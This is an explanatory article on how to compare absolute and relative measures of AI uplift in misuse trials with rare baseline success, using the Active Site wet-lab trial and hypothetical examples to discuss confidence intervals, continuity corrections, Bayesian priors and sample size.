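# Absolute and Relative Measures of AI Uplift When Baseline Success Is Rare

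## What an uplift trial measures, and how each summary behaves when success is rare

An uplift trial measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance at a task. One group does the task with AI, another does it without, and the researchers compare the results. Some trials cover ordinary work like programming and legal research, but many test whether a language model would help someone misuse it, for example by helping an untrained person break into a computer network or produce a dangerous virus. Testing the model alone can't settle this, because a model that does well on virology questions may still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. Companies act on the results of these trials. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that Anthropic's in-house trials found notable uplift in acquiring bioweapons,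 and that this finding contributed to the stricter safety designation of the company's model Claude Opus 4.

On the hardest tasks, almost nobody succeeds without AI, and often almost nobody succeeds with it either. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran a trial with 157 participants for the UK's AI Security Institute, and nearly all participants in every group failed to complete the more difficult simulated attacks. Results are hard to summarize when success is rare. Suppose that one person in a thousand succeeds without AI and ten in a thousand succeed with it. AI has then multiplied the success rate by ten, which is a relative measure of uplift, and raised it by 0.9 percentage points, which is an absolute measure. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one will probably judge the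 danger differently from a reader who sees only the other. Medical researchers, who compare rates of disease and death in the same way, have disagreed for more than sixty years about which measure to use.

### The two arms

In the simplest design, researchers randomly assign each participant to an arm that may use AI or a control arm that may not. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average in skill, motivation and everything else, so the researchers can attribute a difference in results to AI access if it is larger than chance would produce.

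*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial of AI uplift. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on a series of tasks that together model the production of a virus. Seventy-seven of them could use the leading language models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, including Google, Wikipedia, YouTube and discussion forums, which they could read but not post on. The researchers blocked language models on the participants' laptops and on the network. They also blocked email and messaging apps to prevent help from people outside the trial. The main outcome was end-to-end success, meaning completion of all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI achieved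 it, as did five of the 76 without.

Other trials set different limits on what the control arm can use. Zhang and colleagues also gave their control participants ordinary internet search, but had them switch to a search mode without Google's AI-written summaries. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift trials and found that control arms vary widely. Some allow only basic search or non-AI tools, while others include access to human experts or alternative software. Uplift is always relative to what the control arm has, so none of these choices is neutral. One interviewee pointed out that even programmers without an AI coding assistant already had autocomplete. A trial meant to inform a decision about misuse needs to give its control arm resources similar to those a would-be attacker would otherwise use.

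Each arm yields one number. The probability of success without AI is the baseline, p0, and the probability of success with AI is p1. In the trial by Hong and colleagues the estimates are 6.6% for p0 and 5.2% for p1. (The word "baseline" has other uses. Paskov and colleagues keep it for a reference point across studies, and some researchers mean a measurement of the same participants before the experiment starts.)

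Both probabilities depend on the task, who attempts it, what tools they have and how much time they get. A trial that ran for eight months instead of eight weeks would presumably find higher values of both. The probabilities also cover everyone the researchers assigned to work with or without AI, whatever those people then did. Hong and colleagues counted the 25 participants who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures, so their p1 is the success rate of novices who were offered AI rather than of novices who used it well.

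AI may also make no difference or reduce success. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such experiments, avoids the term "uplift" because it presupposes an improvement. In the laboratory trial, slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without it, but with only nine successes in total, the difference could easily be due to chance.

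### Five ways to compare p0 and p1

In 1958 the Canadian physician and biostatistician Mindel Sheps published "Shall we count the living or the dead?" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. She described a problem with two choices: whether to count successes or failures, and whether to compare the counts relatively or absolutely. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2024), a study of effect measures, opens by quoting her. If a new treatment lowers mortality, a researcher can report the extra survivors, the percentage increase in the living or the percentage decrease in the dead, and Sheps observed that these figures are often quite different. Researchers running an uplift trial face the same choices when they count the people who complete the task and the people who don't.

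Five measures cover the usual answers.

| Measure | Formula | Value if AI has no effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk difference | p1 − p0 | 0 |
| Risk ratio | p1 / p0 | 1 |
| Odds ratio | [p1 / (1 − p1)] / [p0 / (1 − p0)] | 1 |
| Failure ratio | (1 − p1) / (1 − p0) | 1 |
| Number needed to treat | 1 / (p1 − p0) | infinite |

"Risk" is a term from medicine that means only the probability of the outcome, which here is success at the task. The **risk difference**, or absolute uplift, is −1.4 percentage points for the laboratory trial.

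The **risk ratio**, or relative uplift, is the figure reported in phrases such as "2.5×". For the laboratory trial it is 0.79. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose a ratio of this kind, performance with AI divided by performance without it, as the main metric for harmful uplift. They argue that non-specialists understand it easily and that, because it has no units, it can be compared across tasks that are scored differently.

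An **odds ratio** compares odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 20% chance of success corresponds to odds of 0.25, or one to four. When events are rare, odds and probability are nearly equal because the denominator is close to 1, so a 1% chance corresponds to odds of 0.0101. The difference grows as events become more common. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prostate cancer trial in which an overall risk of 0.23 corresponded to odds of 0.29. Odds ratios appear in trial reports largely because logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them. Whenever there is an effect, the odds ratio is further from 1 than the risk ratio, so a reader who mistakes it for a risk ratio will overestimate the effect. Cochrane,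 which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, describes this error in its handbook as quite common in published work.

The **failure ratio**, which epidemiologists know as the survival ratio, is the risk ratio for people who fail. It falls below 1 when AI helps. Its distance from 1 has a concrete meaning that the risk ratio lacks:

1 − (1 − p1)/(1 − p0) = (p1 − p0)/(1 − p0)

The right-hand side is the share of would-be failures that AI turns into successes, provided that AI never causes anyone to fail who would have succeeded without it. Huitfeldt (2022) recounts in *Mindel C. Sheps* that Sheps reasoned this way about harmful exposures. Using the example of smoking and mortality, she argued for measuring the proportion harmed among those who would have survived as non-smokers, since only they can be harmed. Similarly, AI that makes attacks more likely to succeed can add successes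 only among people who would otherwise have failed. Huitfeldt also argues that the failure ratio may stay constant between groups with different baselines, which matters when applying a trial's result to other people.

The **number needed to treat** is one divided by the risk difference. In medicine it is the number of patients who must receive a drug for one extra patient to benefit, and in an uplift trial it is the number of people who must receive AI access for one extra success. Its main drawback, Colnet and colleagues note, is that it becomes infinite when there is no effect, which makes a confidence interval around a weak result awkward to describe.

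Sheps's choice between counting successes and counting failures matters for only some of these measures. Swapping them changes the sign of the risk difference but not its size, and turns the odds ratio into its reciprocal (2 becomes 0.5), so neither measure loses or gains information. But the risk ratio becomes the failure ratio, and neither of those can be calculated from the other without knowing p0 or p1.

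### Two hypothetical trials

Two hypothetical trials test the same AI system, one on an easy task and one on a hard task. On the easy task, 40% of people succeed without AI and 60% with it. On the hard task, 0.1% succeed without AI and 1% with it.

| | Easy task (40% to 60%) | Hard task (0.1% to 1%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk difference | 20 points | 0.9 points |
| Risk ratio | 1.5 | 10 |
| Odds ratio | 2.25 | 10.1 |
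| Failure ratio | 0.667 | 0.991 |
| Number needed to treat | 5 | 111 |

AI has a far larger effect on the hard task when measured by the risk ratio, but an effect about 22 times larger on the easy task when measured by the risk difference. With a thousand people in each arm, AI access produces 200 extra successes on the easy task and nine on the hard task. The failure ratio also shows a larger effect on the easy task, where AI prevents a third of the failures, compared with fewer than one in a hundred on the hard task. The odds ratio, like the risk ratio, is larger for the hard task, but the gap is smaller because the easy task's odds ratio is 2.25, compared with a risk ratio of 1.5.

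Such reversals happen with real data. *Death or survival, which you measure may affect conclusions* (Shannin and Brumback, 2022) compares death rates among COVID-19 patients in Italy and Mexico in June 2020, setting aside other differences between the countries for illustration. Among patients in their forties, 0.9% died in Italy and 7.5% in Mexico. Among those in their sixties, 10.6% died in Italy and 25.3% in Mexico. The risk ratio is 8.3 for the younger group and 2.4 for the older, which suggests that Mexico's less prepared health system harmed the younger patients more. The risk difference is 6.6 percentage points for the younger group and 14.7 for the older, which suggests that it harmed the older patients more.

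Shannin and Brumback also proved that if the risk ratio and the failure ratio rank two groups in the same order, the risk difference and the odds ratio must rank them in that order too. The easy and hard tasks don't meet this condition, since the risk ratio ranks the hard task higher and the failure ratio ranks the easy task higher. When the two ratios give different orders, a statement that AI "helps more" with one task than with another has no meaning unless the speaker names the measure.

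Absolute and relative figures each leave out information, so a relative figure is not inherently more misleading than an absolute one. *What's the Risk*, a guide to these measures for medical readers, points out that a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% and a rise from 45% to 90% both have a risk ratio of 2, although the first adds 0.1 percentage points and the second adds 45. Conversely, Cochrane notes that a difference of two percentage points may be a rise from 58% to 60%, which hardly matters, or from 1% to 3%, which may matter a great deal.

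### What happens as the baseline approaches zero

Success rates in misuse trials are low, and in that range absolute and relative measures of uplift can diverge widely. If the success rate with AI (p1) stays at 1% while the rate without it (p0) falls toward zero, the absolute difference p1 − p0 never exceeds one percentage point, but the ratio p1/p0 grows without limit.

| p0 | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Risk difference | Failure ratio | Number needed to treat |
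| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 2 | 2.01 | 0.50 points | 0.995 | 200 |
| 0.2% | 5 | 5.04 | 0.80 points | 0.992 | 125 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10.1 | 0.90 points | 0.991 | 111 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 101 | 0.99 points | 0.990 | 101 |
| 0 | undefined | undefined | 1.00 points | 0.990 | 100 |

If the success rate with AI stays fixed, the risk ratio grows without limit as the baseline success rate, p0, approaches zero. Each tenfold drop in p0 multiplies the ratio by ten. When p0 is zero, the ratio is undefined because it would require dividing by zero.

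The odds ratio follows it. Rearranging the formulas gives

odds ratio = risk ratio × (1 − p0)/(1 − p1)

and when both probabilities are small the last factor is nearly 1, so the two ratios are almost equal. A small p0 alone isn't enough for this. If hardly anyone succeeds without AI but half succeed with it, the factor is close to 2 and the odds ratio is about twice the risk ratio.

The risk difference, p1 − p0, instead approaches p1 as p0 approaches zero. At a baseline of 0.01%, the two differ by only 0.01 percentage points. When the baseline is negligible, absolute uplift is therefore practically the same as the success rate with AI, and the number needed to treat approaches 1/p1.

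The failure ratio approaches 1 − p1, which is close to 1 whenever p1 is small. Its distance from 1 carries the same information as the risk difference, even though the ratio appears to change little. Shannin and Brumback make the equivalent observation for rare deaths and bankruptcies. When success probabilities are low, the five measures therefore fall into two groups: the risk ratio and odds ratio in one, and the risk difference, failure ratio and number needed to treat in the other.

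When a person has no ability to do a harmful task unaided and acquires it through AI, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag" that warrants the highest level of scrutiny. The flag rightly draws attention to the step from impossible to possible, which is a change in kind. But any p1 above zero triggers it, so a system that raises the chance of success from zero to one in a million gets the same infinite score as one that raises it from zero to 90%. A tiny change in the baseline can also change the ratio enormously. If the true baseline is one in a billion rather than zero, the ratio for the one-in-a-million system drops from infinity to 1,000, though the practical risk is almost the same. And a control arm with no successes does not show that the true baseline is exactly zero, which matters when p0 has to be estimated from a small sample.

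### The ceiling on the risk ratio

At the other end of the scale the risk ratio runs into a limit. Since p1 is a probability and cannot exceed 1,

risk ratio ≤ 1/p0

Within any single study, the baseline sets the maximum possible risk ratio. In Cochrane's example, a baseline of 66% caps the ratio at about 1.5. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* notes that a few textbooks describe the ratio as ranging from zero to infinity, which is true only across all conceivable studies.

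On the easy task above, where 40% succeed unaided, the risk ratio cannot exceed 2.5, even if every participant succeeds with the AI system. On the hard task the ceiling is 1,000, and a system with which 99% of users still fail scores 10. This weakens the case that Vaccaro and colleagues make for using the ratio as a common measure across tasks. They suggest, as an example, planning trials to detect a ratio of at least 5, but no system can reach 5 on a task at which more than 20% of people succeed without it. If an evaluator ranks tasks by their risk ratios, only tasks with low baselines have room to rise to the top.

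Unlike the risk ratio, the odds ratio has no ceiling set by the baseline. With a baseline of 40%, a system that raised success to 99% would have a risk ratio just under 2.5 and an odds ratio of about 150. Statisticians like odds partly because they lack this ceiling, but this also makes a large odds ratio easy to misread when the baseline is high.

Converting a risk ratio into a risk difference, or the reverse, requires the baseline rate, though either figure limits what the other can be. Zhang and colleagues scored written answers to biology problems and summarise the results in one relative figure, reporting that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it. If that is a plain ratio of two accuracy rates, control accuracy was at most 24%, because anything higher would push accuracy with AI past 100%. The risk difference could then be anywhere from just above zero to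 76 points. Aguirre and colleagues instead report that, on the easiest of their simulated attacks, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with a technical background, though the effects were generally not statistically significant. A rise of 18 points implies a risk ratio of at least 1.22 (from 82% to 100%) but sets no upper limit on it.

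### Small changes in the control arm

If p0 in the hard task were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, one more person per thousand would succeed without AI. The risk ratio would fall by half, from 10 to 5, while the risk difference would fall only from 0.9 to 0.8 percentage points. A change of the same size in the AI arm, from 1% to 1.1%, would raise the ratio only from 10 to 11. The ratio is more sensitive to small changes in the arm without the AI under test because that arm's success rate is the denominator.

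Many ordinary decisions could shift p0 by a tenth of a point, such as recruiting a slightly more skilled group, allowing an extra week or providing a better search engine. Cheating could also shift it. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expects cheating to be a more prominent problem in uplift trials than in drug trials, because a control participant with internet access can find a chatbot far more easily than a patient can obtain an experimental drug. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted to occasional use of AI, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

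Secret AI use in the control arm can distort the risk ratio more when success is rare. If a share c of the control arm secretly uses AI and succeeds at the rate p1, the observed baseline becomes (1 − c) × p0 + c × p1. The risk difference shrinks by exactly the share c, whatever the baseline, and the risk ratio cannot exceed 1/c, however large the true ratio is. If a tenth of the control arm cheats on the hard task, the difference drops from 0.9 points to 0.81, while the ratio drops from 10 to 5.3. On the easy task, the same amount of cheating reduces the difference from 20 points to 18 and the ratio from 1.5 to 1.43. If nobody could do the task without AI, the true ratio would be infinite, but the observed ratio would be 10 with the same amount of cheating.

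Trials of the usual size could not detect such shifts in the baseline. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. If half of 110 participants are in the control arm, the expected number of successes there is 0.055 at a baseline of 0.1% and 0.11 at a baseline of 0.2%. In either case, the control arm will most likely have no successes.

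## Estimating uplift from few or no successes

Researchers have to infer p0 and p1 from the number of successes in a trial. Small counts make these estimates imprecise, and the error is usually much worse for the ratio than for the difference. In the laboratory trial, for example, the researchers planned for roughly 45 people to complete all three core tasks, but only nine did.

### The Active Site trial

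Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 26 June and 22 August 2025. The 153 novices could attend 39 sessions of four hours each. They had a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a four-hour course on using language models, but no instructions for the tasks. Each task had a goal and a pass mark, and participants could attempt it as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which arm each sample came from. Participants in the AI arm used models whose safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) were switched off.

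The three core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. There was also a warm-up task and a final measurement task. Hong and colleagues report these results for everyone they randomized:

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Risk difference in points (95% interval) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
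| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of possible true values that are reasonably compatible with the data. If researchers repeated a trial many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

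For completing all three core tasks, the data exclude an increase of more than 6.9 percentage points and a ratio above 2.62. The researchers had planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference of 21.6 points and a ratio of 2.15. The result excludes the planned difference by a wide margin but does not exclude the planned ratio. AI therefore did not enable an extra fifth of these novices to succeed, but it remains unclear whether AI doubled their chances.

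This happens because the baseline was about a third of what the researchers expected. Doubling 6.6% adds only 6.6 percentage points, so a result that rules out large absolute differences can still be consistent with a doubling.

Neither interval can be converted into the other using the observed baseline, because the true baseline is uncertain too. Applying a ratio of 2.62 to the observed 6.6% gives a success rate of about 17%, an increase of 10.7 points, which is outside the interval for the difference. The two intervals don't contradict each other, because the same ratio gives a smaller difference if the true baseline is lower. For example, a rise from 3% to 8% is a ratio of 2.7 but a difference of only five points.

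### What people expected, and what the trial could detect

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report median forecasts of 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The medians were 8% and 16% among superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions, and 30% and 40% among virologists.

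The trial excludes all three gaps between these medians (15, 8 and 10 points) but none of the corresponding ratios (2.25, 2 and 1.33). The gap between two medians is only a rough guide to the uplift a typical forecaster expected. The virologists were furthest off on both success rates, but their ratio is close to the 1.32 that the researchers later estimated by pooling all the tasks.

The low baseline also reduced the trial's power, its probability of detecting a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues had aimed for 90% power, which required about 75 people per arm at the planned success rates. Using the baseline they observed, they calculated about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 (a success rate with AI of about 12%) and 73% for an odds ratio of 3 (about 17%). So if AI had doubled the novices' chances of success, the trial would probably not have detected it.

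The planned rates came from pilot simulations, which put success at molecular cloning without AI at 58.5%. The actual rate was 18%. I think the most practical lesson for anyone planning another trial is that overestimating the baseline success rate removes most of the trial's statistical power.

### Borrowing strength from the other tasks

Nine successes are too few for a precise estimate, so Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together, which had about 280 successes in total. The model assumes that AI's effects on the tasks are similar but not identical, and it allows for differences in ability between participants. For the three core tasks together, it gives a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and its starting assumptions are right. For a "typical"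 task, meaning a hypothetical new task of the same kind, the risk ratio is 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

The trial's results therefore include two upper limits of 2.62, each for a different quantity. One is a confidence limit on the ratio for completing all three core tasks, based on nine successes. The other is a credible limit on the ratio for one typical task, based on the pooled model. The difference matters because ratios for single tasks can compound. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.9.

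The pooled estimate is more precise than the raw ratio, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people succeeded. It also relies on tasks such as micropipetting, which most people passed in both arms. It is reasonable evidence that the average effect was modest, but weaker evidence about the effect on completing the full sequence.

Partial progress points in the same direction. The researchers had set a milestone for each task before the trial, and a larger share of people reached it with AI than without in cell culture (75% against 65%), molecular cloning (29% against 24%) and RNA quantification (18% against 9%). In virus production, 13% of each arm reached it. When the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI arm was ahead at every step except the last one in molecular cloning. This is weaker evidence than leads in 21 of 22 independent comparisons would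 be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to persist. In a separate model of how far people got, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

### The November 2026 reanalysis

Researchers at RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks to find out where people had failed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) looks at molecular cloning, where participants had to choose materials and a method before starting the hands-on work.

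Of the 77 people in the AI arm, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, but many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were right. The reanalysis instead counted what people used in their last attempt. By that count, 33 had chosen correctly, and 29 of those had also picked a workable method. Twelve of the 29 succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage is 41%, rather than the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count.

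This changes the explanation for the failures more than it changes the estimate of uplift. Twelve of 77 people in the AI arm still completed the task, so p1 is 16%. The 29 who planned correctly were probably more able than the rest, and comparing them with a similarly selected group from the control arm would no longer be a randomized comparison. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled these participants. If bad advice held people back in 2025, repeating the trial with newer models could show a larger effect.

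### Why the ratio is harder to pin down

Active Site notes in its summary of the trial that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Moving one success from the control arm to the AI arm would raise the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.23, and moving two would raise it to 1.97.

The usual formula for the uncertainty of a risk ratio shows why. With *a* successes among *n1* people with AI and *c* successes among *n0* people without it, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is approximately

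√(1/a − 1/n1 + 1/c − 1/n0)

When success is rare, 1/a and 1/c are much larger than the other two terms, so the precision of the ratio depends almost entirely on the number of successes, not the number of participants. The standard error of the difference is roughly √(a + c)/n when each arm has n participants, so it shrinks as participants are added, even if the added participants all fail.

Suppose the trial had been ten times as large but had still produced only nine successes, 4 of 770 with AI and 5 of 760 without. The interval for the difference would shrink from about 17 points wide to about 1.5, from −0.9 to 0.6 points. The interval for the ratio would run from about 0.21 to 2.9, slightly wider than a similar calculation gives for the real trial. The larger trial would be convincing evidence that AI added less than one percentage point, but it would be no better than the real trial for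 judging whether AI doubled the success rate.

### A control arm with no successes

In a hypothetical trial, none of 50 people succeed without AI and three of 50 succeed with it. The observed difference is six percentage points, and the ratio is undefined.

A common fix is to add a small number to every cell of the table, meaning the successes and failures in both arms. This is a continuity correction, and the usual number is 0.5. The ratio becomes 3.5/51 divided by 0.5/51, which is 7. But nothing in the data favours 0.5 over any other small number, and the choice matters enormously:

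| Added to each cell | Estimated baseline | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.9% | 4 | 5.8 points |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 7 | 5.9 points |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 31 | 6.0 points |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 301 | 6.0 points |
| 0 | 0% | undefined | 6.0 points |

If the control arm has no successes and an equally large treatment arm has three, adding a constant k to the successes and failures in each arm gives a success-rate ratio of 1 + 3/k. An analyst can therefore produce any ratio above 1 by choosing k. The difference between the two success rates changes little as long as k is small relative to the size of each arm.

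Zero successes among 50 people still provides evidence about the baseline. If the true baseline is p, the probability that all 50 people fail is (1 − p)^50, which equals 5% when p is about 5.8%. A higher baseline would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. For larger groups, this value of p is close to 3/n, where n is the number of people, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. Here it gives 3/50, or 6%.

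So the control arm's 50 failures are compatible with a baseline as low as one in a billion or as high as almost 6%, which is the success rate observed with AI. The true ratio could therefore be in the millions or near 1. Showing that the baseline is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 control participants with no successes.

### Score-based and exact intervals

The simplest confidence interval is the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors. It fails for a result of 0 out of 50, because the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

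A score-based interval avoids this by calculating, for each possible true rate, how much the results would vary if that rate were correct. The interval includes the rate if the observed count is close enough to the expected count, given that variation. For a single rate, this is the Wilson interval, which runs from 0% to 7.1% for 0 of 50 and from 2.1% to 16.2% for 3 of 50.

An exact interval is calculated from binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. For 3 of 50 it runs from 1.3% to 16.5%. For 0 of 50 the upper limit is again 7.1%, which is higher than the 5.8% above because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Exact intervals contain the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is, but they are usually wider than necessary. Wilson intervals contain it close to 95% of the time on average, but can fall slightly short for particular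 values. An evaluator who is most worried about understating a danger therefore has reason to prefer the exact interval.

To get an interval for the difference, Hong and colleagues used Newcombe's method, which combines the Wilson intervals of the two arms. Writing l and u for the lower and upper Wilson limits in each arm, the limits are

lower = (p1 − p0) − √[(p1 − l1)² + (u0 − p0)²]

upper = (p1 − p0) + √[(u1 − p1)² + (p0 − l0)²]

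For the hypothetical trial, this method gives a range of roughly −2 to 16 points without a correction for the zero. The result is usable because it shows that AI may have made no difference and probably didn't add more than 16 points.

For the ratio, they used Koopman's method, which applies the score approach to candidate ratios. In the hypothetical trial, it gives a lower limit of about 0.8 and no upper limit. This interval summarizes the data accurately and is more informative than a corrected ratio of 7 or 31 alone.

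### Fisher's exact test

Fisher's test checks whether chance alone could easily have produced the observed split. It takes the total number of successes as given and calculates how often random assignment would put at least as many of them in the AI arm as were observed there.

In the hypothetical trial there are three successes, all with AI. If AI made no difference, that would happen with probability

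(50 × 49 × 48)/(100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.12

so the result is weak evidence of uplift. With no successes in the control arm, at least five people in the AI arm would have to succeed before this one-sided probability fell below 5%.

Hong and colleagues originally planned a z-test, which relies on a normal approximation. They switched to Fisher's test because there were so few successes, and did so before learning which participants were in which arm. The one-sided P value was 0.759. With nine successes in total, the uplift would have been significant only if at least eight had been in the AI arm.

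The test keeps the rate of false alarms at or below the chosen level however small the counts are. But the actual rate is often well below that level, which reduces power when it is already low. The test also doesn't estimate the size of the effect, so it can't replace an interval.

### Continuity corrections and methods for pooling trials

Adding 0.5 to each cell can also create an apparent effect when the arms differ in size. If nobody succeeds among 50 people using AI or 100 people without it, the adjusted success rates are 0.5/51 and 0.5/101. This gives a risk ratio of about 2, although the trial contains no evidence of any effect.

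Sweeting and colleagues proposed a correction in 2004 that depends on the size of each arm. StatsDirect's *Meta-analysis Options* gives the formula. If R is the size of the control arm divided by the size of the treatment arm, the analyst adds 1/(R + 1) in the treatment arm and R/(R + 1) in the control arm. In this example R is 2, so the additions are 1/3 and 2/3, and the risk ratio is 1, which removes the spurious effect. With arms of equal size, though, both additions are the usual 0.5, so the method doesn't change the estimate for the hypothetical trial with 0 of 50 and 3 of 50.

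These corrections come mostly from meta-analysis, where researchers combine several trials and need a usable number from each. *Much ado about nothing* (Bradburn et al., 2007) tested 12 ways of doing this on simulated sets of five to 19 trials, with baselines between 0.1% and 10%. Most methods gave biased answers when events were rare, including the standard Mantel-Haenszel method with 0.5 added to the cells. Methods based on the risk difference had low power. Abandoning ratios altogether is therefore risky, because an interval that looks narrow in percentage points can still be wide compared with the effect.

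In simulations, Peto's method for the odds ratio did best when events were rarer than 1%. It compares the number of successes in the AI arm with the number expected if AI had no effect, so it needs no correction. But the simulated effects ranged from none to a fivefold reduction, and researchers running a misuse trial may be looking for a tenfold increase. Peto's method handles such large effects badly. With arms of equal size and no successes in the control arm, it gives an odds ratio of about 7.4 whether three people in 5,000 succeed with AI or 30 do.

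Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2009), in *Why add anything to nothing?*, propose comparing the arcsine of the square root of each success rate instead of using ratios. This measure is defined even when both arms have no successes, but an arcsine difference of 0.25 is hard to translate into numbers of people or attacks. It can also overstate the evidence from a small trial. For 0 of 50 against 3 of 50, the difference is about 2.5 times its usual standard error, which would normally count as significant, but Fisher's test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.12.

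### Firth's penalized regression

Researchers often adjust for participants' experience or other characteristics, usually with logistic regression. If nobody in the control arm succeeds, ordinary logistic regression can't produce a finite estimate of the odds ratio. The model's fit keeps improving as the odds ratio increases, so software may report a huge number with an even larger standard error.

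The statistician David Firth devised a penalty that keeps the best estimate finite. It lowers the fit of extreme estimates by an amount that depends on how much information the data contain. For a simple comparison of two arms, the result is identical to adding 0.5 to each cell. In the hypothetical trial, this gives an odds ratio of 7.4 and an implied risk ratio of 7.

Firth's method reduces a known bias in small samples and extends to models with several variables, where there is no simple table of cells to correct. But a finite estimate isn't necessarily well supported by the data. The estimate of 7 still comes from the penalty, and a different penalty would give a different number.

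### Bayesian priors

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believes before seeing the data, and updates it with the results. For a success rate, a convenient choice is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, which acts like a record of a earlier successes and b earlier failures. After x successes in n attempts, the average estimate of the rate is

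(a + x)/(a + b + n)

Adding 0.5 to each cell as a continuity correction gives the same estimates as using a prior equivalent to half a success and half a failure in each arm. Analysts who make this correction are in effect using a prior, but they don't have to justify it.

When there are no successes in the control arm, the prior can decide the ratio. Take the same trial and give the AI arm a prior worth one success and one failure, so that p1 is 4/52, or 7.7%. Three analysts then bring different beliefs about the baseline:

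| Prior for the baseline | Estimated baseline | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 successes in 76 attempts | 4.0% | 1.9 | 3.7 points |
| 1 success in 100 attempts | 0.67% | 11.5 | 7.0 points |
| 1 success in 10,000 attempts | 0.01% | 773 | 7.7 points |

All three saw the same 100 participants. Their ratios differ by a factor of 400 and their differences by a factor of two. (The ratios here divide one average estimate by the other. The average of the ratio itself is infinite for the last two analysts, because their distributions leave too much probability close to zero, so they would have to report a median instead.)

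Priors can still be useful. The first analyst's prior comes from the control arm of the Active Site trial, and it would be a sensible starting point for a repeat with similar novices and the same tasks. In reflections published by the AI evaluator METR (2026), a co-author of the trial counts this baseline among its main contributions because experts had disagreed so much about what novices could do. A Bayesian analysis uses that kind of evidence and states the assumption openly, so others can challenge it. But a prior can seem neutral when it isn't, so when successes are this scarce, an analyst should show the result under several priors.

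The same goes for the other methods. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, the Cochrane handbook's chapter on pooling studies by Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, recommends sensitivity analyses, which repeat a calculation with different reasonable choices to see whether the conclusion holds. In the hypothetical trial, a conclusion about the difference would mostly hold, but one about the ratio would not.

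### How many participants a trial needs

The number of people required in each arm for 80% power, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)]/(p1 − p0)²

Because the difference in the denominator is squared, the required sample grows quickly as success becomes rarer and the difference shrinks, even if the ratio stays the same.

| Without AI | With AI | Risk ratio | People per arm | Expected successes (without AI, with AI) |
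| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 20% | 2 | about 200 | 20, 40 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 2 | about 320 | 21, 42 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 2 | about 23,500 | 24, 47 |
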